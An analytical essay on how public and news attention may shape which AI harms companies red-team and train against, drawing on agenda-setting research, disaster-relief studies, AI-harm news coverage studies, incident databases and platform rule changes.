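# How public attention shapes which AI harms are red-teamed and trained against

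## How harms get into safety data, and how public attention is studied

AI companies use safety data to test whether a language model behaves harmfully and to train it not to. The data consists of prompts, the model's responses, ratings of those responses, and the written rules behind the ratings. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People ask these chatbots about nearly everything, so a reply can hurt someone in more ways than anyone can write tests for. A company therefore picks some harms and writes prompts for those. How the model handles the rest depends on whatever else it has learned.

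Public attention may help explain which harms AI companies red-team and train against. A harm that has been on the front page is easy for a safety team to think of and embarrassing to have missed. Law may also play a part, since some content is illegal regardless of news coverage. So may cost and testability, meaning how easily someone can turn a harm into a prompt and a response that a judge can mark as good or bad. These explanations overlap, and separating them requires some knowledge of how companies make safety data and what half a century of research on news and government has found about attention. Most of that research isn't about AI, but it is useful because political scientists have long studied institutions with more problems than they can handle, and governments keep much better public records than AI companies do.

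### From a concern to a trained behavior

In a hypothetical case, people recovering from eating disorders ask a chatbot to plan their meals, and some of the plans help them eat less and less.

First, somebody has to notice the harm and name it. That might be a clinician who hears the same story from three patients, a user who complains, a reporter, an academic, a regulator or an employee. Many harms never get past this step. The users may like their meal plans, and each clinician may see a single case and think it a fluke. When harms build up slowly or are spread thinly over many people, there is no obvious moment to raise the alarm.

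Next the company has to decide what counts as harmful. A policy writer drafts a rule that separates a low-calorie lunch, which millions of people want for good reasons, from coaching someone into starvation. The writer files the rule under a harm category, a named type of harm such as self-harm or fraud. Together the categories form a harm taxonomy, the structured list the company uses to plan its tests and label its data. The company may decide at this point that the behavior is acceptable because diet advice is legal and popular, and then it doesn't test for the harm or train against it. The harm can also be missed if the writer files it under self-harm and everyone who later works with that category looks only for suicide and cutting.

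Many of the prompts come from red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its failures. Red teamers can be employees, contractors, outside experts or other language models. A harm is left out if none of them comes up with it, and how easily it can be tested also matters a great deal. For example, a request for a 500-calorie daily meal plan fits in one message, but the same harm can also develop over four months of daily conversations in which each reply looks harmless by itself. A team with a week to deliver will write the one-message version.

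The model answers the prompts, and annotators label the answers, for example as harmful or acceptable. Annotators can be people or models, and they usually follow the written policy. An annotator who knows little about eating disorders may mark a harmful meal plan acceptable because it is polite and well organized. If two of three annotators do this and the company keeps only the majority label, the data won't show that the third saw the problem.

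The ratings finally become tests, training examples, or both. For a test, the company runs the prompts on a new model and counts the failures. The tests it runs on every new model before release are its baseline safety tests. For training, developers adjust the model to make it more likely to produce the kind of response that annotators preferred. A company needs training to fix the failures its tests find, and tests to check whether the training worked. Harms can still go unaddressed at this stage. A few dozen examples among hundreds of thousands may be too few to change the model's behavior, and a test that a team runs once after a complaint won't catch the same failure in the next model unless the team adds it to the baseline.

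In practice, these steps don't always happen in this order. A red teamer sometimes finds a harm that nobody has named and reports it to the policy writers, and a scandal can lead a company to write prompts before definitions.

Losses at five points add up quickly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a harm has an 80 percent chance of getting through each one. Its chance of getting through all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Now suppose that public attention raises the chance at each point to 95 percent, because staff have read about the harm, the policy team feels pressure to define it, red teamers think of it and annotators recognize it. The product is now about 77 percent. A modest advantage at every step has more than doubled the harm's chance of ending up in the data, and somebody who examined only one of the steps would have seen a difference of fifteen points. (The sum treats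 the steps as independent. They are not quite, since a well-defined harm is also easier to write prompts for.)

### News coverage and what people think matters

Salience is how prominent an issue is in the news or in people's minds at a given time, whatever its real size. Agenda-setting is the process by which the amount of coverage an issue gets affects how much importance people and institutions give it. The American journalist Walter Lippmann described the idea before it had that name, writing in 1922 that people respond to pictures of the world in their heads, which the press largely supplies. In 1963, the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about.

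Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign and published the result in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided voters, whom they expected to be the most open to campaign news, what the key issues were. Over roughly the same weeks, they measured how much coverage each issue got in the newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that reached the town. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the ranking by coverage almost perfectly, with a correlation of +.97 for prominently placed stories.

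That number is a correlation across only five broad issues, and a near-perfect correlation is less remarkable with so few points. McCombs and Shaw also pooled the voters' answers, so the figure does not show that a voter who saw more coverage of an issue worried about it more than a neighbor who saw less. Later studies found strong but lower correlations. McCombs reviewed them and reported that the great majority of comparisons were at +.50 or better. One comparison, between news magazine coverage over the whole of the 1960s and Gallup polls on the most important problem facing the country, had a correlation of +.78.

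Applied to safety data, agenda-setting predicts that harm categories with more news stories in the past year will tend to have more test prompts, even after allowing for how common and how serious each harm is. The effect would work through policy writers, red teamers and annotators, who follow the news like everybody else. It would influence which subjects they consider important, rather than their opinions on those subjects. For example, two policy writers can disagree completely about how a chatbot should answer questions on abortion while both assume that the subject belongs on the list of harm categories.

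### Attention that fades and runs out of room

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad, usually worse than they will be once the public notices, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic series of events alarms the public, which is also confident that the problem can be solved soon. In the third, people realize what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored, and by then a different issue is usually gaining attention. In the fifth, the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention, though interest occasionally revives.

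Downs did not think that every problem goes through the issue-attention cycle. Problems that go through it tend to harm a minority, typically under 15 percent of the population. They result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. A chatbot harm can fit that description well. If a model agrees too readily with its users, most of them enjoy it and a small number are harmed.

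He also argued that the programs and agencies governments set up during a burst of public interest almost always outlive it. The American War on Poverty, for example, produced the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was still running after poverty had faded as a central issue, though on less money than the problem called for. If companies behave the same way, each burst of news about a harm should add a batch of prompts, and perhaps a new category, to their safety data. Additions would then tail off, but the tests would stay. There would be no tests for a harm still in its pre-problem stage, however bad it was.

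Downs relied on observation rather than counts. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) counted 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which held 67 percent of the events for the environment but only 29 percent for natural resources. They also compared the peaks with answers to 79 Gallup polls. Public concern and organizational activity peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve policy areas, and in four more, activity peaked a decade after public concern.

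After the peak, they reported, activity fell but stayed on average 66 percent higher than before it. This figure is less reliable than it looks, because it rests on five policy areas, and one of them, education, peaked in the last decade of the data, leaving no later activity to measure. Housing peaked in the 1940s, and its activity in later decades was about the same as in the 1930s. The data also cover only seven years of the 1930s, which makes activity before a 1940s peak look lower than it was. The finding about what kind of activity followed the peak seems more reliable. In commerce, replacements of existing organizations made up 38 percent of events in the 1930s, when the New Deal was creating new ones, and 76 percent in the 1940s. By analogy, once a scandal has put a category into a harm taxonomy, most later work will probably go into splitting, rewriting and expanding that category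 rather than into harms that never caused public alarm.

The cycle describes one issue at a time. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) considers all issues together and treats public attention as a scarce resource for which problems and their promoters compete. Every arena in which people discuss problems has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many it can hold at once. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, a later article on blogs, gives newspaper column space and television airtime as examples of this limit. A problem needs continuing drama to keep its place, and because the arenas are linked, more attention in one leads to more in others. As Geels and Penna (2015) summarize the outcome, a few problems reach "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most remain at the margins.

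A safety team is an arena in this sense because it has a limited number of policy writers, annotation hours and weeks before a release. Carrying capacity therefore predicts that when a newly prominent harm comes in, work on less dramatic harms should shrink, even though those harms may have many victims. Agenda-setting alone does not imply this, since a company could respond to a scandal by hiring more people. The model also predicts that different companies' lists of harms will look alike because their staff watch the same arenas, although copying each other's taxonomies or obeying the same laws would have the same effect. Language models can now write test prompts by the thousand, which eases part of the limit, but they have probably done less to free up the people who decide what counts as a harm.

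### Institutions that ignore signals and then overreact

Imagine a government that watched many indicators of trouble, gave each a sensible weight, and adjusted its policies every year in line with the total. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, worked out what its record would look like. The government's overall reading of the world at time t is an index,

Lₜ = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₖIₖ + gₜ

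in which each I is an indicator, each w is the weight it gets for relevance and reliability, and g is random error. The indicators themselves may jump about, since wars and financial crises do not arrive smoothly. But the central limit theorem, a basic result in statistics, holds that the sum of many separate quantities falls into a bell curve so long as no few of them dominate. Policy changes keyed to the index would then form a bell curve as well, with moderate changes common and enormous ones nearly absent.

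Jones and Baumgartner pooled the yearly percentage changes in categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003, after inflation. These real budget changes formed a tall, narrow peak with long tails, with far more years of almost no change and of huge change than a bell curve would have. Other researchers had found the same shape in British and German national budgets, in Danish local government and in Texas school districts.

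Their explanation is that institutions process information disproportionately. Because attention is scarce, institutions give most indicators almost no weight until something forces one to the front, and then they suddenly give it a very large weight. Their example is Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused detainees. Policy makers had plenty of information pointing to problems there but treated it as irrelevant until the photographs came out.

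Institutional procedures make the pattern worse. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) used "friction" for the obstacles that an institution adds between a signal and a decision. They argued that more friction leads to longer periods without change, followed by more drastic changes, and checked this against 15 data sets. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found that friction increases toward the later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark.

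Safety data is therefore likely to change in jumps. A category would stay the same while complaints accumulate, then grow by more than the latest evidence warrants. The jumps should also become less frequent and larger at later stages of the path from concern to data. An employee can add a concern to a list in a minute, but changing the baseline safety tests takes money, the agreement of several teams and a gap in the release schedule. These tests should therefore go the longest without changing and change the most when they are updated.

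Earlier researchers inferred disproportionate processing from governments' actions without measuring the information governments received. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that a government reacting in exact proportion to news that came in bursts would also act in bursts. It therefore measured the information too, comparing front-page stories in the *New York Times* with hearings in the US Congress from 1996 to 2006. In ordinary times, more stories on a topic went with more hearings on it. Each additional story went with a larger increase in hearings during "media storms", which are sudden, large surges in coverage.

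Walgrave and colleagues gave two institutional reasons for expecting this. First, Congress either holds a hearing or doesn't, so weak signals produce no response. Second, once some politicians act, others rush to follow, reacting to one another instead of the original problem. Both reasons have plausible counterparts in an AI company. A harm category needs a full definition, a guide for annotators and a set of tests, and no lab wants to lack a test that its rivals advertise. However, Walgrave and colleagues did not claim that coverage has an independent effect. The news may simply be how Congress learns of events that would have led it to act anyway.

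### News pressure and disaster relief

That reservation applies to nearly all of this research. Coverage and action tend to occur together, but a serious event produces both, and officials who have already decided to act may tip off reporters. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) gets around this problem by using the other news of the day, which changed how much coverage a disaster got without changing how bad the disaster was.

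In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no American relief. A storm of similar size had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered that storm, the US ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, and its victims received American relief.

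Eisensee and Strömberg compiled data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. For each, they recorded whether the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, generally the first US agency on the scene, had provided relief, which it did in 19 percent of cases. They also searched an archive of network evening news and found stories about roughly one in ten of the disasters. They measured competition from other news in two ways. The first was whether the Olympic Games were on in the days after the disaster. The second, "news pressure", was the number of minutes that the median broadcast gave to its top three segments, averaged over the following forty days. On the day of O. J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, the top three segments took up sixteen and a half minutes.

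An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. The Olympics lowered these chances by about 5 and 6 points, respectively. As one would expect, neither news pressure nor the Olympics was significantly related to the number of people killed or affected, after controlling for year, month, country and type of disaster.

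Eisensee and Strömberg estimate the effect of coverage on relief by dividing the effect of busy news on relief by its effect on coverage. If busy news prevents coverage of four disasters in a hundred and relief for three, and the lost coverage is the only reason for the lost relief, then coverage was decisive for about three in four of the disasters that lost it. With controls for deaths and people affected, they put the effect at 68 percentage points. The standard error is 25 points, so the effect is very probably real but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 20 to over 100 points.

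The effect also applies only to marginal disasters, the ones that make the news on a quiet day and miss it on a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have brought relief with or without television coverage, and many small disasters would have received none either way. For disasters in general, the paper's estimate of the average effect is no more than about 16 points. That is the gap in relief between covered and uncovered disasters of similar measured severity, and differences in unmeasured severity probably inflate it.

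The study's weak point is its assumption that lost coverage is the only reason for the lost relief. A scandal or a war that fills the news may also distract officials directly. To address this, the study dropped the observations in the top third of news pressure for each year. That left a comparison between ordinary and slow news periods, and slow news is unlikely to be a reason in itself to send aid. The estimated effect of coverage barely changed, although with so little variation left, some of the underlying results lost statistical significance. Leaving out the Summer Olympics of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, all politically charged, made no difference either. These checks answer the objection well, but not completely.

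The study does not show why coverage worked. Viewers may have lobbied their representatives, politicians may have wanted good publicity, or officials may have read the coverage as a sign that the public cared. The coverage may also have made people think the disaster was more important, which is agenda-setting in the strict sense. The difference would matter in an AI company. A company protecting its reputation has reason to test for what a reporter could find in an afternoon, while one whose staff have come to believe that a harm is important will also test for versions that no reporter is likely to see.

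Coverage also heavily favored some victims over others. The networks covered around 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but under 5 percent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that a food shortage had to kill about 39,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one, and that a disaster in Africa had to kill about 45 times as many people as one in Europe. Coverage depended much more on the number of deaths than on the number of people affected. Ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by about ten percentage points, while ten times as many people affected raised it by three. Relief responded equally to both. These findings come only from American television before 2002, but much broader data show that coverage still favors certain kinds of disaster. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million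 articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries, and found that cross-border coverage was heavily skewed toward earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, with less for floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

Embassies differ from AI companies in ways that limit the comparison. For most of the period, a declaration let the head of a US mission release up to $25,000, and a decision that small is probably easier to sway than a decision to retrain a model. Companies also answer to customers, investors and courts more than to voters, so their response to controversy needs separate evidence. The distinction between marginal and certain cases should apply to AI companies better than the numbers do. Companies will test for bomb-building instructions whatever is in the news, and they will never test for some trivial annoyances. Coverage can make the most difference for harms between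 these extremes, like the meal plans, which a reasonable safety team could include or leave out.

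## Which AI harms the news reports

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured how much English-language outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa covered different AI harms. Across the whole sample, harms to jobs, the economy and the environment got the most coverage, with deliberate misuse close behind. Harms from people relying on AI too much got the least.

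The researchers searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 40 terms, such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". After removing press releases and obscure sites, they had 178,172 links. Many links led to paywalls or dead pages, and the researchers retrieved 31,252 articles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified the articles that described an effect of AI and summarized each negative effect, producing 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles. It then assigned each summary to one of seven domains from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a taxonomy that combines 56 earlier ones.

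The table gives the percentage of each country's articles on AI harms that mentioned at least one harm in a given domain. An article can count under several domains. The last column pools the articles from all six countries.

| Risk domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 | 36 |
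| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 | 20 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

Misuse was the most reported domain of harm in four of the six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harms lead the pooled figures because 64 percent of the articles came from the United States. If every country counted equally, the two domains would be tied at about 35 percent.

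The extremes in the top row are also less informative than they look. They come from Israel and South Africa, which contributed only 266 and 206 articles, and a single outlet (*The Jerusalem Post* and *Daily Maverick*, respectively) published more than 70 percent of each country's articles. Without these two countries, the range is 29 to 37 percent instead of 25 to 45 percent. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the high figures for discrimination in Israel and South Africa may reflect conflict in the Middle East and the legacy of apartheid, but the interests of the two newsrooms could also explain them.

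Human-computer interaction got the least coverage everywhere. Its two subcategories are overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on a chatbot, and the loss of human control over decisions. The domain's narrowness does not fully explain its low coverage. A broader domain will include more articles, and the socioeconomic domain has six subcategories, but misinformation and privacy also have two each and got about twice and one and a half times as much coverage, respectively.

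The model's labels were also less reliable for human-computer interaction. The researchers checked them against 300 summaries they had labeled by hand. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, and is 1 at best. The model averaged 0.90 over the seven domains but scored 0.76 on this one, and the 300 summaries probably held only a handful of examples because so few articles mentioned these harms. The true share of articles that did could easily be some points above or below 9 percent, but only a large error would move the domain out of last place. A bigger limitation is that the articles stop in October 2024, and coverage of people's dependence on chatbots may have grown a good deal since.

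### Same category, different harm

Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets on the right differed from all the others, including the center-right. Only 26 percent of their articles on AI harms mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm, compared with 37 percent on the left and 40 percent on the center-right, which includes *Forbes* and Fox Business. Outlets on the right put more emphasis than those on the left on misuse (43 percent against 36) and on discrimination and toxicity (36 percent against 25). The share for misinformation was about the same on both sides.

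Outlets on the right published only about 6 percent of the American articles, and roughly half of those came from two sites, Hot Air and NewsBusters, so the figures are weak evidence about conservative media in general. In the discrimination category, outlets on the right reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of color and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Outlets on the left reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of color, and on a woman who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her after a facial recognition error.

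The left and right also focused on different harms in domains where the language was less political. On human-computer interaction, the left worried about doctors accepting an AI's output without enough scrutiny, while the right worried about AI deepening loneliness. On system safety, the left wrote about guardrails that users can easily break, while the right wrote about human extinction.

A company that responded to either set of stories would add prompts to the same harm category, but the prompts would have almost nothing in common. An overreliance test made up of medical questions won't show whether a chatbot encourages a lonely user to stop seeing friends, and counting prompts by category would not reveal that gap.

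### How the taxonomy changes the ranking

Half a year before the six-country study, the same researchers sorted a larger sample with a different taxonomy. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the same news database and months but covered 27 countries and 16,312 articles that described harms. The three started from the AIR taxonomy, which other researchers had compiled from eight government policies and 16 company policies. Two of the three then read 1,060 summaries of harms from the news and added a category whenever nothing in the taxonomy fitted.

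Journalists had been reporting kinds of harm for which a taxonomy built from official policies had no category at any level. The 16 categories added to cover them include overreliance, mental and emotional harm, environmental harm and existential risk. A company that planned its tests only from official policies could miss these harms, and news coverage would help it find them.

Societal risks appeared in 51 percent of articles, legal and rights-related risks in 33 percent, cognitive risks in 14 percent, content safety risks in 8 percent, existential risks in 7 percent and environmental risks in 2 percent. Much of the large difference between these results and those of the six-country study comes from how each taxonomy divides risks into categories.

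| Harm | Six-country study | 27-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and water use | Socioeconomic and environmental: 36%, first of seven | Environmental: 2%, last of six |
| Overreliance on AI | Human-computer interaction: 9%, last of seven | Cognitive: 14%, third of six |
| Political deception | Malicious actors and misuse: 33%, second of seven | Societal: 51%, first of six |
| Privacy violations | Privacy and security: 15%, sixth of seven | Legal and rights-related: 33%, second of six |

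Environmental harm most clearly shows how a study's categories affect its results. It is the least-covered category in the 27-country study but belongs to the most-covered domain in the six-country study, where it is grouped with job losses, inequality and the concentration of power. Someone who read only the six-country study might conclude that the press was giving AI's energy use plenty of attention. Overreliance, by contrast, is grouped more broadly in the 27-country study, where its category also includes harm to mental health and the loss of human creativity.

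Societal risks reach 51 percent because the category combines two common subjects that are separate categories in the six-country study. Economic harms appeared in about 25 percent of the articles, and deception and manipulation, especially in politics, appeared in about 19 percent.

Accuracy also explains part of the difference. GPT-4o did much worse with this taxonomy, with an average F1 score of 0.60. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only six of their 12 top-level categories, those where the model had found at least 70 percent of the true cases. In some of these six, more than a third of the labels it assigned did not match the researchers' own, though many of the mismatches were defensible. With so many mismatches, the one-point gap between content safety and existential risk means very little. Environmental risks also rank last among only the six reported categories, and the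 omitted ones include system failures, which accounted for a fifth of articles in the other study.

The top two categories ranked in the same order in all six regions studied, but some lower categories varied. Content safety, which includes child abuse material and violent or sexual content, accounted for 16 percent in the Middle East, about double the global figure. The researchers suggest that shared ideas of what is newsworthy, or the technology industry's influence on reporting, could make outlets resemble one another. This would fit the idea that arenas of attention are linked. However, every article was in English and free to read, and none came from Latin America, so the sample leaves out much of the press most likely to differ.

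For safety data, the claim that the news neglects a harm is therefore meaningful only at a fixed level of detail. The eating disorder case from earlier shows that the same harm can fit more than one of the larger categories. In the MIT taxonomy, a harmful meal plan could count as exposure to toxic content, which includes unsafe advice, or as overreliance and unsafe use. The model had to assign each summary to one domain, so the harm would have gone either to a domain with 20 percent of coverage or to one with 9 percent.

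### Themes that rise, return and decline

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) follows coverage over time, so it can show rises and falls that pooling almost three years of articles would hide. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, sorted media reports of AI harms into 14 themes. Some themes took a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and some declined. Attention shifted among themes including synthetic media (such as deepfakes), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health.

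The intermittent pattern modestly corrects Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which attention revives only occasionally. If some AI harms keep returning to the news, a company gets several chances to add tests for them, but it may get just one for a harm whose share of coverage only declines.

These patterns describe shares of coverage, and a share can fall while the number of stories grows. If a theme goes from 30 stories out of 100 to 60 out of 300, its share drops from 30 to 20 percent although the number of stories doubles. The share is the better guide to how coverage influences a company if staff can keep only a few issues in mind. But a company that fears bad publicity will care about the number of hostile stories, so a theme with a shrinking share may still worry it more every year.

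### Why incident counts partly measure attention

Two of the most commonly cited AI incident databases, which collect cases in which AI has caused harm, consist largely of news reports. A safety team that consulted them to avoid following the headlines would therefore still be relying largely on news coverage. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, describes one of them, the AI Incident Database, as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. By October 2025, it held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

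The other is the OECD's automated monitor, the source of the 14 themes. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then screen the roughly 1,000 daily events that involve AI and keep between 10 and 30. These are events in which AI caused harm, which the OECD calls incidents, or plausibly could cause harm, which it calls hazards. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days. Later articles are likely to show up as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news for weeks may be counted more than once.

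By late November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,400 entries and accurately described itself as a "media discourse monitor". The hazards from two days that month include a speech by the pope about AI in warfare, a bank's forecast that AI could displace 24 million jobs, and a researcher's warning of catastrophe by 2027. Another entry covers a surge of more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea, which the monitor attributes to AI-driven hacking, so the whole surge counts the same as the pope's speech.

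None of this makes the monitor useless. A record of what the world's press says about AI harms is exactly what one needs to study salience. Trouble starts when somebody reads the count as a measure of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three things that any raw count mixes together, and one can write them as a product:

reported incidents = amount of AI use × harms per use × chance that a harm gets reported

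Suppose that AI use doubles, each use becomes a third less likely to cause harm, and public interest makes each harm 50 percent more likely to be reported. Reported incidents would then double (2 × ⅔ × 1.5 = 2), even though each use had become safer. Actual reports of AI incidents grew by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth, and the total for 2025 had passed that for 2024 by October. Those figures alone can't show whether the growth came from more use, a higher risk of harm per use, or more reporting.

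One remedy is to measure incidents as a share of all AI-related events in the news. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were increasing in number but stable as a share. By late November, the share was falling, according to the monitor's own page. Much of the growth in incidents therefore seems to come from the growth in AI news. But the share doesn't measure the rate of harm, because a busy month of product launches and investment deals would lower it even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

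*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* goes further and estimates use and attention separately. For self-driving cars, it divides incidents by the miles driven autonomously in California. For deepfakes, whose use nobody records, it relies on how many people have bookmarked the main open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. To tell real changes in risk from bursts of reporting, it adds Google Trends data on how often people search for a subject. This approach is sensible, but people also search more when a harm really has become worse, which is the same problem Eisensee and Strömberg faced with disasters. A model that attributes the whole burst to attention will subtract some of the harm along with the publicity.

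Harms that never become events are harder to correct for, because there is no count to adjust. The repository AIAAIC, also widely used, defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public", according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). Under that definition, four months of increasingly dangerous meal plans would not be an incident until something sudden happened, such as a hospital admission that reached the press. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of cases in the AI Incident Database, acknowledges that rating one incident at a time misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI. Yet job loss belongs to the domain with the most news articles in the pooled count. A harm can thus be prominent in the news and still go unrated, while gradual overreliance is less likely to receive either news coverage or a rating.

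Harm taxonomies also depend on news. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* cites one taxonomy of privacy risks built from 321 publicly reported incidents and another of AI failures built from 283. Suppose a company plans its tests with taxonomies like these and then checks its priorities against an incident database. The two would probably agree well because both draw on news coverage, so the check would not reveal a harm that both had missed. Finding such harms requires reports that reach a database without going through a journalist, and the OECD plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions.

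### Whether one AI risk crowds out another

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination. This fear is reasonable if attention is as scarce as Hilgartner and Bosk thought. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

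Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. They were much more worried about the immediate harms to begin with.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which hearing about one risk makes people care less about another. It is weaker evidence about crowding out in newsrooms and companies, because a survey participant can worry about extinction and discrimination at the same time, while an editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than months of coverage.

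Little of the news coverage by late 2024 was about extinction. Existential risks appeared in 7 percent of the articles in the 27-country study, against 33 percent for legal and rights-related risks. The figures can't rule out that these stories displaced some coverage of other harms, because nobody knows what editors would have published instead, but there were too few of them to have displaced most of it. Shares are also a poor test of displacement, because when one theme's share grows, the others' combined share has to shrink, even if editors publish as many stories about them as before.

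An AI company's safety team is more likely to run short of time than of concern, so a survey of its opinions could miss how a scandal over one harm crowds out work on others. Work schedules would show the crowding out if other categories of harm got no new prompts in the weeks after the scandal.

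## How public controversy changes what companies test

Social media companies faced public anger over harmful content well before chatbots became popular, and their responses may indicate how AI companies behave. *Public Platforms* (Ananny and Gillespie, 2016) describes a cycle that begins with a "public shock", an incident that attracts wide criticism, casts doubt on how a platform works, and puts pressure on its owners to act differently. If the public indignation that follows is strong enough, the company makes an exception to its usual practice.

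Their main example is the ride-hailing company Uber. When New York shut its subway for Hurricane Sandy in October 2012, demand for cars jumped and Uber's pricing algorithm reportedly more than doubled many fares. Customers complained, the press reported the story, and within days Uber suspended the increases. After an investigation by New York's attorney general, Uber agreed in July 2014 to cap its prices during emergencies. It extended the cap to the rest of the United States but not to other countries. That December, a gunman took hostages in a Sydney shop, and people trying to leave the area found that Uber was charging up to four times the normal fare. Uber removed the increase, offered refunds and later apologized.

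Uber had fixed the problem where people had complained. Ananny and Gillespie argue that an outcry usually concerns one company and one incident, and that it fades once the company responds or critics turn to something else. An exception also leaves the general rule in place. Capping prices in emergencies, for example, implies that raising them at other busy times is fine. Exceptions can also be temporary, as when Meta, the owner of Facebook, stopped running political ads after the polls closed in the 2020 US election and lifted the ban the following March.

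If AI companies behave similarly, they will respond to a scandal by testing for close copies of the incident, and the same failure may remain in another language or product. But a baseline safety test should last longer than an exception because it is a standard part of every release. Chatbots may also cause fewer public shocks than social media. Ananny and Gillespie point out that personalized services make it hard for users to tell how many others have the same problem. Thousands of people can see a violent video on YouTube, but usually only the user sees a chatbot conversation, and they may not see anything wrong with it.

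### Bad press and new rules

Accounts of particular scandals can mislead, because people tend to remember the ones that led to change. To test the pattern more systematically, researchers compared news coverage of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with changes to the platforms' rules. They collected 19,560 articles that named one of the platforms in the headline, published between 2005 and the start of 2021 by 26 American and British outlets. Software labeled 34 percent as negative, and most of these were about Facebook. The researchers also counted 252 substantial changes to terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines from 2007 onward.

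The researchers analyzed the two records with a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the hazard, the chance that an event happens at a given moment if it has not happened yet. Because a platform can change its rules repeatedly, they used a version for recurrent events and restarted the clock after each change. They also reset the running total of negative coverage to zero each time, on the theory that a change relieves the pressure.

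Each additional unit of accumulated negative coverage was associated with a 6 percent higher hazard of a rule change a week later. The increases compound, so ten units would raise the hazard by about 79 percent (1.06¹⁰ ≈ 1.79). The association was strongest in the first three months after the previous change and was gone after about 32 weeks. Bad press may therefore speed up revisions to rules that are already changing, but there is no sign that it led to changes in rules that had stood for most of a year.

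The researchers did not look at what the rule changes were about, which is the biggest gap in this evidence for anyone interested in safety data. A platform that rewrote its privacy policy after a run of stories about harassment counted as having responded. The results therefore can't show that coverage of a harm leads to rules against that harm.

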